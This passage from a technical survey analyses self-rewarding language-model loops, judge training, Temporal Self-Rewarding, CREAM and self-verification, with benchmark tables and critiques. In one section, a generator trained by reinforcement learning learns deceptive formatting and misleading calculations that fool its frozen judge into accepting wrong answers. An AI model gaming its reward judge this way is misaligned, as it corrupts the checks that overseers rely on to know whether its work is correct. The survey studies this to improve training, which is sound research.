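which is a straight line in *Q*. If *P* is 0.8 and *Q* is 0.6, the bracket equals 0.78. It would be lower if *Q* rose to 0.8, but it is lowest, at 0.22, when *Q* reaches 1. The loss therefore pushes the prompted judge past agreement to certainty. It does this whether or not the favoured answer is better. When the two judges are confident in opposite directions, each pulls the other its way, and nothing in the loss indicates which is right.

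The full objective adds DPO, but only on pairs where both judges currently prefer the same answer:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{1}[\text{judges agree}]\cdot \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}
$$

with α set to 1. Each round starts with 4,000 unlabelled pairs, and the judges label them again at every training step. The judge thus moves within a round, whereas in the original loop it changes only between rounds. CREAM, a related method, instead checks whether implicit rewards agree between rounds.

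This is explicit judge training because the loss acts directly on the prompted judge's verdicts. The loop uses no outside labels, since the prompted judge learns from another judge in the same network. Human preferences are used only before the loop, in 2,000 seed examples made from 500 Open Assistant pairs.

### What agreement bought

Zhou and colleagues compared the method with three loops that take their labels from a single judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B.

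| Source of labels | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| Implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% |
| External reward model (Skywork-Reward-8B) | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% |
| Both internal judges, with consistency training | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% |

The loop with the untrained prompted judge produced no net improvement, as expected from near-random labels. Consistency training gained 14 points. Starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, it raised the win rate from 22.06% to 35.02%, with almost all of the gain in the first two rounds. Accuracy on school mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed with any method.

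Surprisingly, two weak internal judges outperformed a strong external one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the external model was trained on other models' answers and so judged the answers in this study less well. The comparison was also uneven, because the external model labelled every pair once per round, while the internal judges could relabel pairs during training and drop the doubtful ones. An external judge that could do the same might have closed some of the gap.

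To see which parts mattered, the researchers repeated the third round with one component missing each time.

| Third round | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 24.92% |
| Without several judging prompts | 23.84% |
| Without the adaptive reference model | 23.58% |
| Without the length penalty | 23.44% |
| Without the consistency loss | 22.69% |
| Without DPO restricted to agreeing pairs | 22.43% |

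Without the consistency loss, the round still gained 4.2 of the 6.4 points. The 2.2-point difference is about 18 of the 805 prompts, and each version was run once. The difference may understate the value of judge training, because the starting checkpoint had already had two rounds of it. It may also overstate that value, because half of the consistency loss trains the implicit reward by changing how likely the model is to write each answer, so removing the loss also removes some of the generator's training.

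The evidence on judging accuracy has a similar problem. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy on RewardBench pairs where the two judges agreed rose over the rounds with consistency training and fell without it. This is the most direct sign that the training improved judgement. However, each accuracy figure covers only the pairs on which that method gave a usable verdict, so the methods were scored on different pairs. The judging prompts also differed. The ordinary loop scored answers one at a time, while the new method compared them in pairs and had seed examples of pairwise comparisons. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, changing the form of the question changed judging accuracy by tens of points without any training.

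Filtering by agreement helps even if neither judge learns anything. Two judges that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, are both right on 49% of pairs and both wrong on 9%, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time. This benefit disappears if they make the same mistakes, which is a risk for two judges that share all their weights.

### When the generator and the judge err together

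Disagreement between the two judges at least shows that something is wrong. But if a model writes a mistaken answer and can't detect the mistake when judging, both judges may approve the answer, and the consistency loss will then make them more confident in that judgement.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether a model that fails to improve an answer also tends to misjudge it. They had Gemini 3 Flash introduce an error, such as a reversed condition or a missing step, into good answers to 500 hard prompts. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to repair the answers, with or without a note explaining the fix.

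The main test used pairs of repairs by Qwen3-8B in which only the version written with the note fixed the error. Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct repair 87.7% of the time on prompts where it could fix the error without a note, and 72.2% of the time where it needed one.

The gap is consistent with shared blind spots, but it could also arise because subtle errors are harder for any model to repair and to notice. When Qwen3-8B judged its own repairs, it was right 67.6% of the time. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro caught many of the errors it missed and was right 80.8% of the time. On Gemini 3 Flash's repairs, however, Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right about equally often, at 54.4% and 54.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done no better there because the remaining errors were hard, or because the two Gemini models have similar blind spots. Testing an equally capable judge from another developer would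 have helped to separate these explanations.

Most research on this danger has studied self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text over other models'. The findings conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges of medical answers ranked their own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by 1.22 places on average. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges and found that eight favoured their own text, nine were biased against it and three showed no clear bias.

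Much of the apparent self-preference may be an inability to judge. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that when Qwen2.5-72B had solved a mathematics problem wrongly and another model had solved it correctly, Qwen preferred its own answer 86% of the time. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control to this type of experiment by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often preferred that wrong answer too, and the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

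A uniform preference for the model's own text cancels out inside a self-judging loop, but an inability to recognise wrong answers does not, so it is more harmful. A preference for familiar wording does not cancel out either. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges favour text to which they assign high probability, regardless of who wrote it. Given four answers from the same model, such a judge will tend to pick the most probable one, and DPO will make it more probable still, much as in the loop that Fu and colleagues analysed.

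Training on answers may even make a model worse at catching its own errors. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems with known answers and then check their own and other models' solutions. They measured the benefit of a verifier as

$$
\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{share of all answers that are correct}
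$$

Models gained least from checking their own work. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled theirs. In two Qwen families, the versions trained to reason solved more problems than the base versions and were better at checking models from other families, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers. This counts against emergent judging when a model judges its own answers, which is the case the loop depends on. One benign explanation is that these models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, so the remaining errors may be ones the model has already missed.

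Using a different model as judge does not guarantee independence either. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. No model showed a detectable extra preference for its own text. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public and came from other researchers.

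### Can training the judge reduce shared errors?

Zhou and colleagues' experiment does not show whether a model gets better at finding its own mistakes, because it measures judging with RewardBench, which uses other models' answers. The consistency loss also gives the model no new information.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) provides the best evidence that judge training can help. A model can often find a flaw in a solution by comparing it with a correct one, and the method relies on this. One copy of Qwen3-8B is given a reference solution and criticises the generator's attempt. A second copy, without the reference, learns to produce the same criticism and verdict. It also receives a reward when its verdict is correct.

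The generator was also Qwen3-8B, so the verifier learned to catch errors made by a model with the same starting weights. At the same acceptance rate, solutions accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be correct as those accepted by the untrained one. The generator solved 27.4% of hard mathematics problems after 20 rounds of criticism and revision with the trained verifier, compared with 20.6% with the untrained one.

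Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly, and so did training the model only to solve problems, which is the emergent route to a better verifier. Adding a reward from a meta-verifier had little effect, though the researchers had to use GPT-5.2 instead of the meta-verifier Shao and colleagues had trained on expert grades. Learning from critiques written with access to the reference solution worked much better, presumably because they showed the verifier where each error was. So explicit training can reduce the errors a judge shares with its generator, but here it needed correct solutions from an outside source.

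Training the verifier improved its judgements more than it improved what the generator learned. Wu and Raghunathan took a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve and trained it further to revise its answers after criticism. Its accuracy on first attempts rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier and to 29.8% when the generator criticised itself. In both runs, though, the reward came from known answers, so a poor criticism could waste a revision but could not cause a wrong answer to be rewarded. When the model's own judgements are the only source of reward, a poor verdict can do so.

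## Temporal Self-Rewarding and CREAM: improving the loop without training the judge

The most effective judge training has relied on outside help, such as correct solutions or expert grades. Developers without that help can leave the judge untrained and change how the loop uses its verdicts. Whether this is enough depends on what causes saturation. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributed saturation to the untrained judge, but the loop has other weaknesses that could also cause it.

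### Why similar answers teach the model little

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the problem to the preference pairs. In the ordinary loop, one model writes both answers in a pair. As the model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, and DPO has less difference to learn from. In a four-round run with Llama-3.1-8B, the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

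The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this could matter. For one pair it is

$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]
$$

where Δ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) scales the update. It equals 0.5 at the start of every round, when the model and its reference copy are identical, so it is not what fails. The bracket gives the update its direction, towards the winner and away from the loser. If both answers open with the same sentence, that sentence contributes the same amount to each half of the bracket and cancels out. If the answers are identical, nothing is left.

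The paper extends this to answers that differ in wording but not in meaning. If *h_w* and *h_l* are the model's representations of the two answers, then

$$
\big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big\rVert \le C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert
$$

for some finite *C* that depends on the pair. The gradient must therefore vanish as the representations converge. This is only a ceiling, and *C* may be large, so the bound doesn't tell us how much learning slowed in the experiment. The ordinary loop was in fact still gaining on AlpacaEval in its fourth round.

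The ninefold shrinkage could also have come from the model's own judge getting worse at picking the best and worst answers. GPT-4o-mini scored only the answers that this judge had picked, so worse picks would have narrowed the gap even if the candidates were as varied as before. Scoring every candidate would have separated the two explanations. They may also reinforce each other, because answers closer in quality are harder to rank.

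### Losers from the past, winners from the future

The proposed remedy takes the two answers in a pair from different versions of the model. The researchers first fine-tuned a starting model on 5,000 instruction examples and 1,871 examples of judging by GPT-4o, so this method also begins with seed judge data. Each round then has five steps:

1. The current model and the starting model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
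2. The current model's best answer becomes the winner, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the loser.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
4. The current model scores the new answers. If the best of them beats the winner, it takes the winner's place.
5. DPO on the revised pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the next checkpoint.

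Each temporal round trains two models, so the researchers compared two temporal rounds with four ordinary ones. This equalises the number of training runs but not the amount of generated text. If the ordinary loop also samples seven answers per prompt, it generates 140,000 answers in total, while the temporal loop generates 210,000.

| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
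|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 8.73% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary loop, round 2 | 17.00% | 7.7% |
| Ordinary loop, round 4 | 19.92% | 8.8% |
| Past losers only, round 4 | 25.73% | 13.4% |
| Past losers and future winners, round 2 | 27.94% | 14.6% |

An 8-point lead on AlpacaEval is too large to be chance. Past losers alone produced 5.8 of those points, and they are the much simpler half of the method because they only require keeping the starting model. They also make judging easier, since an old model's worst answer is probably worse than the current model's best. Even a mediocre judge should label most such pairs correctly. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from a stronger gradient and how much from more accurate labels.

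The benefit varied a good deal between models. Length-controlled win rates rose from 21.53% with the ordinary loop to 34.01% with the temporal one for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 25.48% to 30.58% for Mistral-7B. For Llama-3.1-70B they rose from 35.57% to 38.70%, which is not far above the noise. The ordinary loop had not saturated in that model, whose Arena-Hard score climbed in every round, from 13.0% at the start to 38.9% after the fourth. Saturation may therefore be mainly a problem of smaller models, which also tend to be worse judges.

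The gains were smaller on tasks with known answers. Accuracy on school mathematics was 53.0% before the loop, 55.0% after the ordinary loop and 56.3% after the temporal one. The version of the paper presented at the 2026 ICML conference adds that the temporal strategy helped in online reinforcement learning on mathematics.

The paper does not compare the method with Meta-Rewarding, but it notes that the two could work together and leaves combining them to later work. The published scores can't be used to compare the two methods, because the experiments started from different models. The paper also does not measure whether the model's judging improved, so its results are only about the answers.

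### CREAM: learning less from doubtful labels

The temporal method changes which answers form a pair, while *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) keeps the usual pairs and changes how strongly the model learns from them. When two answers are about equally good, the loop still has to label one as better, and DPO then treats that label as certain. Mistakes in these labels can build up over the rounds.

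Their judge is the implicit reward, measured against the starting model. They chose it because models of about 7 billion parameters gave poor scores when prompted. In each round, the model writes five answers to a prompt and ranks them by implicit reward. The previous checkpoint ranks the same five. The consistency rate *C* is the share of answer pairs that both checkpoints put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. If the rankings agree on 8 of the 10 pairs, the rate for that prompt is 0.8. The loss is then

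$$
\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)
$$

The second term is the same DPO loss with the labels swapped. With it, the loss stops widening the gap Δ between the two implicit rewards once σ(Δ), the probability they imply that the winner is better, reaches *C*. Ordinary DPO always widens the gap, though less and less strongly. When *C* is 0.92, the widening stops at a gap of about 2.4, and when *C* is 0.73, at about 1.0. When *C* is 0.5, the loss pulls the two rewards together.

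Wang and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with known answers, covering science, social situations and school mathematics. The ordinary loop in this comparison also used the implicit reward as its judge. The table gives average accuracy. The Llama-2 runs lasted two rounds.

| Checkpoint | Llama-3: ordinary | Llama-3: CREAM | Llama-2 7B: ordinary | Llama-2 7B: CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
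| Before the loop | 80.24% | 80.24% | 49.35% | 49.35% |
| Round 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% | 48.00% | 48.83% |
| Round 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% | 40.08% | 50.51% |
| Round 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% | – | – |
| Round 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% | – | – |
| Round 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% | – | – |

Both models fell well below their starting points in the ordinary loop. CREAM prevented this, although Llama-3 still levelled off after the third round. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2 13B, which fell from 55.41% to 49.33% after two ordinary rounds but rose to 57.46% with CREAM.

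It is less clear that agreement between checkpoints identifies the doubtful labels. When Wang and colleagues replaced the measured consistency rate with a constant chosen by trial, Llama-2 7B reached 49.95% after two rounds, nearly as good as the full method. Llama-3 reached 81.29%, so the measured rate did matter for that model. Giving each prompt its own rate ought to work best if disagreement marks the ambiguous pairs, but it brought Llama-3 to only 82.24%, compared with 83.37% for a single average. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise, because five answers give only a rough estimate for any one prompt. In practice, CREAM makes training more cautious across the whole round instead of singling out uncertain pairs.

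The paper also reports the agreement between CREAM's first two checkpoints inconsistently, as 0.73 in one place and 0.39 in another, and describes the lower figure as acceptable. If the loss had used 0.39, the swapped labels would have outweighed the original ones, and training would have pushed the model towards the losing answers.

CREAM improved the judge by two measures. In the later comparison, the two checkpoints agreed on 92% of pairs, against 46% in the ordinary loop. Checkpoints could agree because they repeat the same mistakes, but CREAM's implicit reward also ranked pairs with known labels more accurately than the ordinary loop's did, both on RewardBench and on the model's own answers. No method's accuracy exceeded about 70%.

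However, DPO trains the implicit reward directly, so this is not evidence of emergent judging in a prompted judge. Wang and colleagues also ran both loops on Llama-3 with a prompted judge, which neither loop trains. The score fell from 80.24% to 77.17% in two rounds of the ordinary loop, but reached 80.59% with CREAM's loss. Softer labels kept a poor prompted judge from making the model worse, but barely improved it.

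### Which judges the generator could fool

A generator can exploit a judge's mistakes more easily in reinforcement learning than in a few rounds of DPO, because it has many more chances to learn which wrong answers the judge accepts. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning without any judge training, a method also known as RLSR. The judges were frozen. Each judge read the question and the generator's final answer, without any surrounding commentary, and replied "correct" or "incorrect".

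The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 19 as 7 × 3 − 2. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and a program can check it exactly. Qwen2.5-7B both generated and judged the solutions, with four different judging prompts.

At first, the judge rejected a growing share of the wrong answers under all four prompts. Under three of them, that share later fell sharply as the generator learned to use deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, the share did not fall sharply, and the generator improved by about 20%, the same as when the checking program supplied the reward.

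The judge's weights were identical in all four runs, so the difference came entirely from the prompt. But the fourth prompt drew on outside knowledge. Simonds and colleagues had revised it repeatedly to reduce false acceptances, which is hard to do without a way to tell which answers are wrong. A developer with no checker for a task would not know which of the four prompts to trust.

They then had Qwen2.5-7B write its own integration practice problems, solve them and judge the solutions. Accuracy on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, rose by 8 points to 43%, slightly above GPT-4o's 42%. The exam has 20 problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than two problems. Progress then stopped. Simonds and colleagues say this was probably because the judge had stayed the same. They suggest updating the judge along with the generator, but did not try it.

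GPT-4o was a more robust judge. With GPT-4o judging, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek went from 50% to 67% on the same exam, and it was still improving when the run was stopped because of the judge's cost. GPT-4o could solve fewer of the problems than the model it was judging, so a judge need not be the better solver. Simonds and colleagues also report that GPT-4o resisted manipulation under a range of prompts that would have left the smaller judge open to it.

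That finding rests on two judges that differ in much more than size, and the paper does not report how often GPT-4o was fooled. In Wang's later experiments on judge hacking, a 7-billion-parameter judge also resisted hacking better than a smaller one. Neither result shows what happens when one model both generates and judges. A more capable model may be harder to fool, but it is also a more capable generator, and Simonds and colleagues leave open which ability grows faster.

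### A guarantee for a different kind of judge

The most general argument for a loop without judge training is the theorem by Fu and colleagues, in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already gives it. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The class of models that training can reach includes the ideal solution to the round's objective.
- The model's most likely answer to any prompt has a probability of at least *c*, in every round and at the start.
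- That answer always leads the runner-up by a margin of at least γ in log-probability.
- The constant β is no larger than roughly 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of pairs per round.

The theorem counts a prompt as a failure if the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After *T* rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of failures is with high probability at most

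$$
\frac{B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad B_T = c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\,\big)^{-(T-1)/2}
$$

Here κ₀ is the average of 1/*p* for the starting model, where *p* is the probability of its most likely answer. For almost every prompt, a model trained on enough pairs puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound. The second term of *B_T* reflects the influence of the starting model and shrinks exponentially as *T* grows.

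Fu and colleagues think this is why repeated rounds succeed where one would fail. They prove that a single round can fail on a constant share of prompts, whatever the algorithm, if κ₀ is about as large as *n*. But under their own definitions, more rounds can at best halve *B_T*. Since *c* is the lowest probability of any favourite in any round, including the start, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/*c*, so the term that shrinks is never larger than the constant term next to it. With 10,000 pairs and *c* at 0.04, *B_T* is at most 10 after one round, 6.1 after two and 5.2 after three, and it never falls below 5.

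The assumption about *c* is also hard to meet for long answers. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion. If that were the model's favourite answer, *c* could be no higher, and the bound would be almost uninformative until each round had more than a billion pairs. The theorem fits short answers better, such as a choice between options.

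Even where the guarantee applies, it is only that the model will become more certain of its top-ranked answer, whether or not that answer is right. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit any external preference.

A collapsed model that confidently gives every problem the same answer can pass this test of success. Majority voting led to such a collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, and *Co-RL* (2026) reports that prolonged training on a model's own majority answers degenerates and then collapses. The theorem's ideal update avoids this because it treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all prompts.

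Rewards of this kind have done well in some experiments. Fu and colleagues cite a case where raw log-probability beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that some gains from rewarding confidence may come from contaminated data, where the model had already seen the test questions.

Very little of the guarantee applies to a prompted judge. The proof requires the reward to be the answer's log-probability, but a prompted judge is useful because it can give a high score to an answer the model was unlikely to write. A theorem covering that case would have to assume something about how often the judge is right. The existing result comes closest to applying when a prompted judge only gives higher scores to familiar wording.

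### Would a better judge still help?

If the judge did not contribute to saturation, replacing it with a better one should change little. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* tried this with two sizes of Auto-J, a separate model built for judging. The table shows both loops at their final checkpoints.

| Judge | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: ordinary | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: temporal | Arena-Hard: ordinary | Arena-Hard: temporal |
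|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 19.92% | 27.94% | 8.8% | 14.6% |
| Auto-J 6B | 20.95% | 22.30% | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| Auto-J 13B | 19.59% | 19.87% | 13.8% | 22.4% |

On Arena-Hard, the larger Auto-J added 5.0 points to the ordinary loop and 7.8 to the temporal one. The temporal loop's change to the pairs added 5.8 points with the model's own judge and 8.6 with the larger Auto-J. The two changes helped about equally, and each helped more when combined with the other. On AlpacaEval with length control, the larger Auto-J didn't help, and it lowered the temporal loop's score by 8 points. The win rate without length control rose to 35.40% in the same run, so this judge probably rewarded longer answers, and length may also account for some of its gain on Arena-Hard.

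In a similar comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced the implicit reward with an outside reward model and corrected its labels using the known answers to the questions. Llama-2 7B then gained 10.0 points in two rounds, against 1.2 with CREAM, so it had been held back mainly by inaccurate labels. With the corrected labels, Llama-3 rose to 83.09% in the first round but slipped to 82.12% in the second, below CREAM's 83.37%. A loop can therefore stop improving even when its labels are much better than the model could produce by itself.

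A weak judge is thus only one of several causes of saturation. These results do not show that emergent judging is enough, because both methods get more out of a judge of a given quality, and neither paper shows a prompted judge improving from round to round. A good way to look for such an improvement would be to run the temporal loop with and without judge training and test the judge on the same labelled pairs after every round. This would also show whether judge training still adds anything once the training pairs no longer limit progress.

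## Learning to Self-Verify: training each skill alone and measuring the other

In a self-judging loop, it is hard to tell whether answering and judging improve each other, because the model does both at once and uses its own verdicts as labels. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained one copy of a model only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge solutions, then tested both copies on both tasks. Every problem had a known answer, so they could reward and test the models without human raters or a stronger model.

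Yuan and colleagues expected better answering to carry over to judging. Here it did so only for the largest of the three models, whose copy trained only to solve became a better judge, almost matching the copy trained to judge.

### Making judging examples from fresh solutions

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The problems came from DAPO-Math-17K, which contains about 17,000 problems, largely from competitions. Both kinds of training used GRPO for 1,000 steps, with 128 examples per step and 8 attempts at each example.

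In solving training, an attempt earned a reward if its final answer matched the reference answer. Judge training needed new examples at every step. The current model wrote 8 solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program marked each one right or wrong. The researchers then cut these 1,024 solutions down to 128:

- They discarded solutions that were malformed, very long or without a single final answer.
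- They dropped any problem on which all 8 solutions were wrong, because it was probably too hard for the model to learn from.
- They spread the remaining examples over many different problems.
- They kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Otherwise the model could have earned most of the reward by rejecting everything early in training, when most solutions were wrong, and accepting everything later.

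The model judged each of the 128 solutions 8 times and received a reward for each verdict that matched the program's mark, but no reward for the solutions themselves.

The two copies received the same number of updates, but judge training cost more, since the model had to write 1,024 solutions before it could write 1,024 judgements. The two tasks also differ in how often a group of attempts teaches the model anything. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so it learns nothing from correctness when all 8 earn the same reward. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, this happens with probability

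$$
p^8 + (1-p)^8
$$

The probability is 66% for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, but under 1% for a verdict that it gets right half the time. A small model working on competition problems may therefore learn more often from judging than from solving. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it would fit their finding that judge training worked particularly well for the smallest model.

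### From solving to judging

To measure judging, the researchers had each model mark solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a separate reasoning model.

| Model | Untrained | After solving training | After judge training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.58% | 45.95% (+0.37) | 62.31% (+16.73) |
| 3B | 59.82% | 55.19% (−4.63) | 65.69% (+5.87) |
| 7B | 64.46% | 68.84% (+4.38) | 69.50% (+5.04) |

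The paper's main claim is that learning to solve does not bring a corresponding improvement in judging. The results for the two smaller models fit this claim well, but the 7B result does not. Training the 7B model to solve produced 87% of the gain in judging that training it to judge did, and the two copies finished only 0.66 points apart.

Emergent judging may therefore grow with scale, in which case explicit judge training could matter mainly for small models. But as model size increased, the effect of solving training went from almost nothing to clearly negative to clearly positive, which is not a consistent trend. Chen and colleagues also report only one run per size, without error estimates, and lacked the computing power to test larger models.

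Other evidence suggests that the answer depends on whose solutions the model judges. Within the model families that Lu and colleagues tested, larger models were consistently more accurate judges, but models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own solutions. The table above covers only another model's solutions, so the 7B model's gain might not extend to its own. A self-judging loop depends on how well a model judges its own solutions, and Chen and colleagues report that this did not keep up with solving.

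The large gain from judge training at 1.5B may overstate how much better the model became at finding errors. The untrained model was right less than half the time, so it may have heavily favoured one verdict or often failed to give a usable one. Training on balanced examples would correct both faults without improving error-finding much. Separate figures for wrong solutions accepted and right solutions rejected would have shown how much of the gain came from correcting these faults.

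### From judging to solving

More surprisingly, the copies that had learned only to judge solved about as many problems as the copies that had learned only to solve. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy: solving training | Accuracy: judge training | Tokens per solution: solving training | Tokens per solution: judge training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
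| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The averages give small benchmarks as much weight as large ones. On MATH500 and OlympiadBench, which have hundreds of problems each, judge training scored higher than solving training at every size. At 7B it scored 74.7% against 70.9% on MATH500. It scored lower at 3B and 7B on two small sets, AMC23 and the 2025 AIME (an American competition). At 7B, judge training scored 11.7% against 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, but 19.4% against 16.3% on the 2024 AIME. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

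Equal scores are impressive only if training on solving worked, and the main comparison leaves out the untrained models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives their scores on the full MATH test, from which MATH500 is drawn, as 55.2%, 65.9% and 75.5%. Each of the six trained copies scored slightly lower on MATH500 than its untrained model did on the full test. The two papers used different settings, so training may not have hurt, but there is little sign that it helped on these problems.

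Judge training does seem to have helped on harder problems. *Re²* (2026), which trained the same 7B model on the same problems, reports that the untrained model scored 11.4% on the 2024 AIME, 7.5% on the 2025 AIME and 51.4% on AMC23. Chen and colleagues' judge-trained copy beat these scores by 4 to 9 points. In *Re²*, solving training reached only 8.6% on the 2025 AIME, so the 18.1% that Chen and colleagues obtained with it may have been unusually high. If so, judge training's largest deficit relative to solving training is partly due to chance in that run.

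Learning to judge could improve solving partly because a model can judge an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. In the paper's notation, a judging example contains the problem and the proposed solution but not the reasoning trace behind it. If the judge saw little more than a final answer, judge training was largely practice at solving problems, with a different reward. Transfer from judging to solving would then be much less surprising, and it would be less likely with essays or advice, which the judge can't check by working out the right answer.

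At 7B, the copy trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens in its solutions as the copy trained to solve. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to check its work only when something was likely to be wrong, instead of adding routine checks that found nothing. But they give no average lengths for the untrained models, so some of the difference may exist because training to solve made solutions longer. *VeriThinker* (2025) independently supports the idea that training to judge shortens solutions. It fine-tuned reasoning models only on a verification task, and their reasoning became much shorter with little loss of accuracy.

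### Recovering from errors and choosing between answers

Chen and colleagues tested whether judge training helps a model notice mistakes while solving. They collected the untrained 7B model's reasoning on 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite it into unfinished solutions of varying length that contained mistakes. Each model then continued from these solutions, and the researchers counted how often it still reached the correct answer. Judge training improved this rate substantially, while solving training improved it only marginally.

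This is good evidence that judge training taught something other than routine problem-solving, since the two copies were about equally good at ordinary problems. The mistakes came from GPT-4.1, though, and a model may notice them more easily than its own. A model could also succeed without finding the error, by ignoring the opening and starting again.

Another test did use the model's own solutions. The 1.5B model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the researchers compared a plain majority vote with one that also used the model's verdicts on those solutions. Each table cell gives accuracy without the verdicts, then with them.

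| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% → 3.3% | 52.2% → 52.4% | 22.4% → 22.3% | 14.3% → 10.7% |
| Solving only | 0.0% → 0.0% | 54.2% → 53.0% | 23.4% → 23.6% | 15.8% → 13.6% |
| Judging only | 3.3% → 6.7% | 55.2% → 56.4% | 25.8% → 27.2% | 16.2% → 16.2% |

Verdicts from the judge-trained copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks and did not lower it on the fourth, but the gains were small, at one problem on the AIME and six on MATH500. Verdicts from the untrained and solving-only copies lowered accuracy in four cases and raised it in two, by only 0.2 points each time. A test on the 7B model would have been more informative, because solving training appeared to produce a good judge at that size.

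The table also gives a baseline for the smallest model. Without the verdicts, 1,000 steps of solving training raised its MATH500 score by 2.0 points and its OlympiadBench score by 1.0, while judge training raised them by 3.0 and 3.4. At this size, judge training at least matched solving training, but solving training had produced only small gains.

### Mixing, ordering or alternating the two tasks

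Since each kind of training seemed to teach something different, the researchers tried three ways of combining them. The simplest trains on both tasks in every step. Another trains on judging for 400 steps and then on solving for 600. The third alternates between blocks of solving steps and judging phases, with each judging phase reusing the solutions from the block before it instead of generating new ones. Every run lasted 1,000 steps. The table gives average accuracy on the same six benchmarks.

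| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both tasks in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

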